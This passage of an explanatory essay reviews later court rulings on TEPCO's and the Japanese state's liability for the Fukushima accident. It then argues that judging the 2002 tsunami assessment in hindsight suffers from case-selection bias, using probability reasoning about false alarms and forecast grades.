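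Later rulings have mostly followed the Supreme Court on the state's liability. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in January 2026 the court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits, leaving in place rulings against TEPCO but not the state. On 2 September, the Osaka District Court also held TEPCO liable but not the state, again because regulation would hardly have prevented the accident, according to 张 (2026), *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. In another case, the Sendai High Court ruled on 16 October that TEPCO again has to pay, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

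Investigators outside the courts have been harsher on TEPCO. The parliamentary inquiry found a "distortion of risk management" at the company, as quoted by the International House of Japan (2026). Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, blame both the hazard analysis and the regulators.

### One case, chosen after the disaster

People study the 2002 assessment because the plant flooded. If researchers choose cases because a disaster followed, a worst-case rule will nearly always look good, since the cases include somebody who warned of something like it. Without a record of false alarms, nobody knows how many other precautions the same rule would have required.

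Even a correct theory would produce many apparent false alarms. If the committee's theory implies a flood once in 540 years, the chance of one within 30 years is about 5%. Of 100 independent sites with the same risk, about 95 would not flood in that time, and their owners might conclude that they had wasted their money. The 2011 flood is also weak evidence for the committee's theory, because the earthquake was so different from the one the theory described.

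Hindsight also affects the choice of precautions. Kanno suspected that the case for watertight buildings relied on knowledge gained from the accident. Miura answered that few experts could have discussed such measures beforehand, because the 2008 calculation hadn't been published. The lack of earlier discussion might therefore mean that experts saw no need for more protection, or only that they hadn't seen the calculation.

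A fairer test could start from the committee's other forecasts. The committee published assessments for several sea areas and graded its confidence in forecasts of large earthquakes at plate boundaries, so researchers could track every forecast graded C, regardless of the outcome. But if most of these forecasts give a particular site only a few per cent chance of a disaster in 30 years, it could take generations to learn whether the grades were right.
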